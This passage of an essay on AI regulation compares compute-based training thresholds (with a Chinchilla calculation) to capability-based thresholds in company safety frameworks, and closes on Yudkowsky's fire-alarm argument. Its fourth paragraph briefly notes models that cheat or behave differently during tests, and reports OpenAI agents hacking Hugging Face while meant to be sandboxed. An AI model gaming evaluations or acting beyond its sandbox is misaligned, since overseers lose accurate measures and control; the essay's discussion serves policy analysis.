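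A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is six operations per parameter per token. For Chinchilla this gives:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 operations

Chinchilla, from 2022, therefore falls below the threshold by a factor of 17. A company can calculate this before training begins, and nobody has to decide whether the model reasons or understands. Language models trained with more computing have usually been more capable, so the threshold covers most of the models people worry about.

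The threshold would be much worse at catching a new kind of design. LeWorldModel was trained in a few hours on one graphics processor. Even five hours at 10^15 operations a second would total 1.8 × 10^19 operations, about 1/500,000 of the threshold. LeWorldModel isn't dangerous, but if LeCun succeeds in building systems that learn from far less computing, they could become very capable before they reached the threshold. The Commission could still add them individually, but only if someone noticed them. The threshold also doesn't account for improvements made after training, such as the two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

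Company safety frameworks more often set thresholds based on what a model can do. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied stricter security and filtering to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this. The decision did not depend on whether Claude was a design for human-level AI, and the same test would work on one of LeCun's world models.

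These thresholds miss abilities that nobody thought to test for and abilities that appear only when someone connects the model to better software. A model that cheats or behaves differently during a test can also get a misleading score. Testing is not always safe. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in sandboxes when they hacked Hugging Face, so a rule that applied only to finished products would have come too late to prevent it. The AI Act largely exempts models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market, which is close to what LeCun wanted.

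One advantage of thresholds is that they could give people a shared signal to act. Yudkowsky's essay helps to explain why this matters. He describes a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10 per cent of the time. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky thought AI would never have an equivalent, because people would always be able to dispute the signs of danger. A threshold agreed before training is an attempt to create one, although a company that set its own threshold can also change it when a model gets close.
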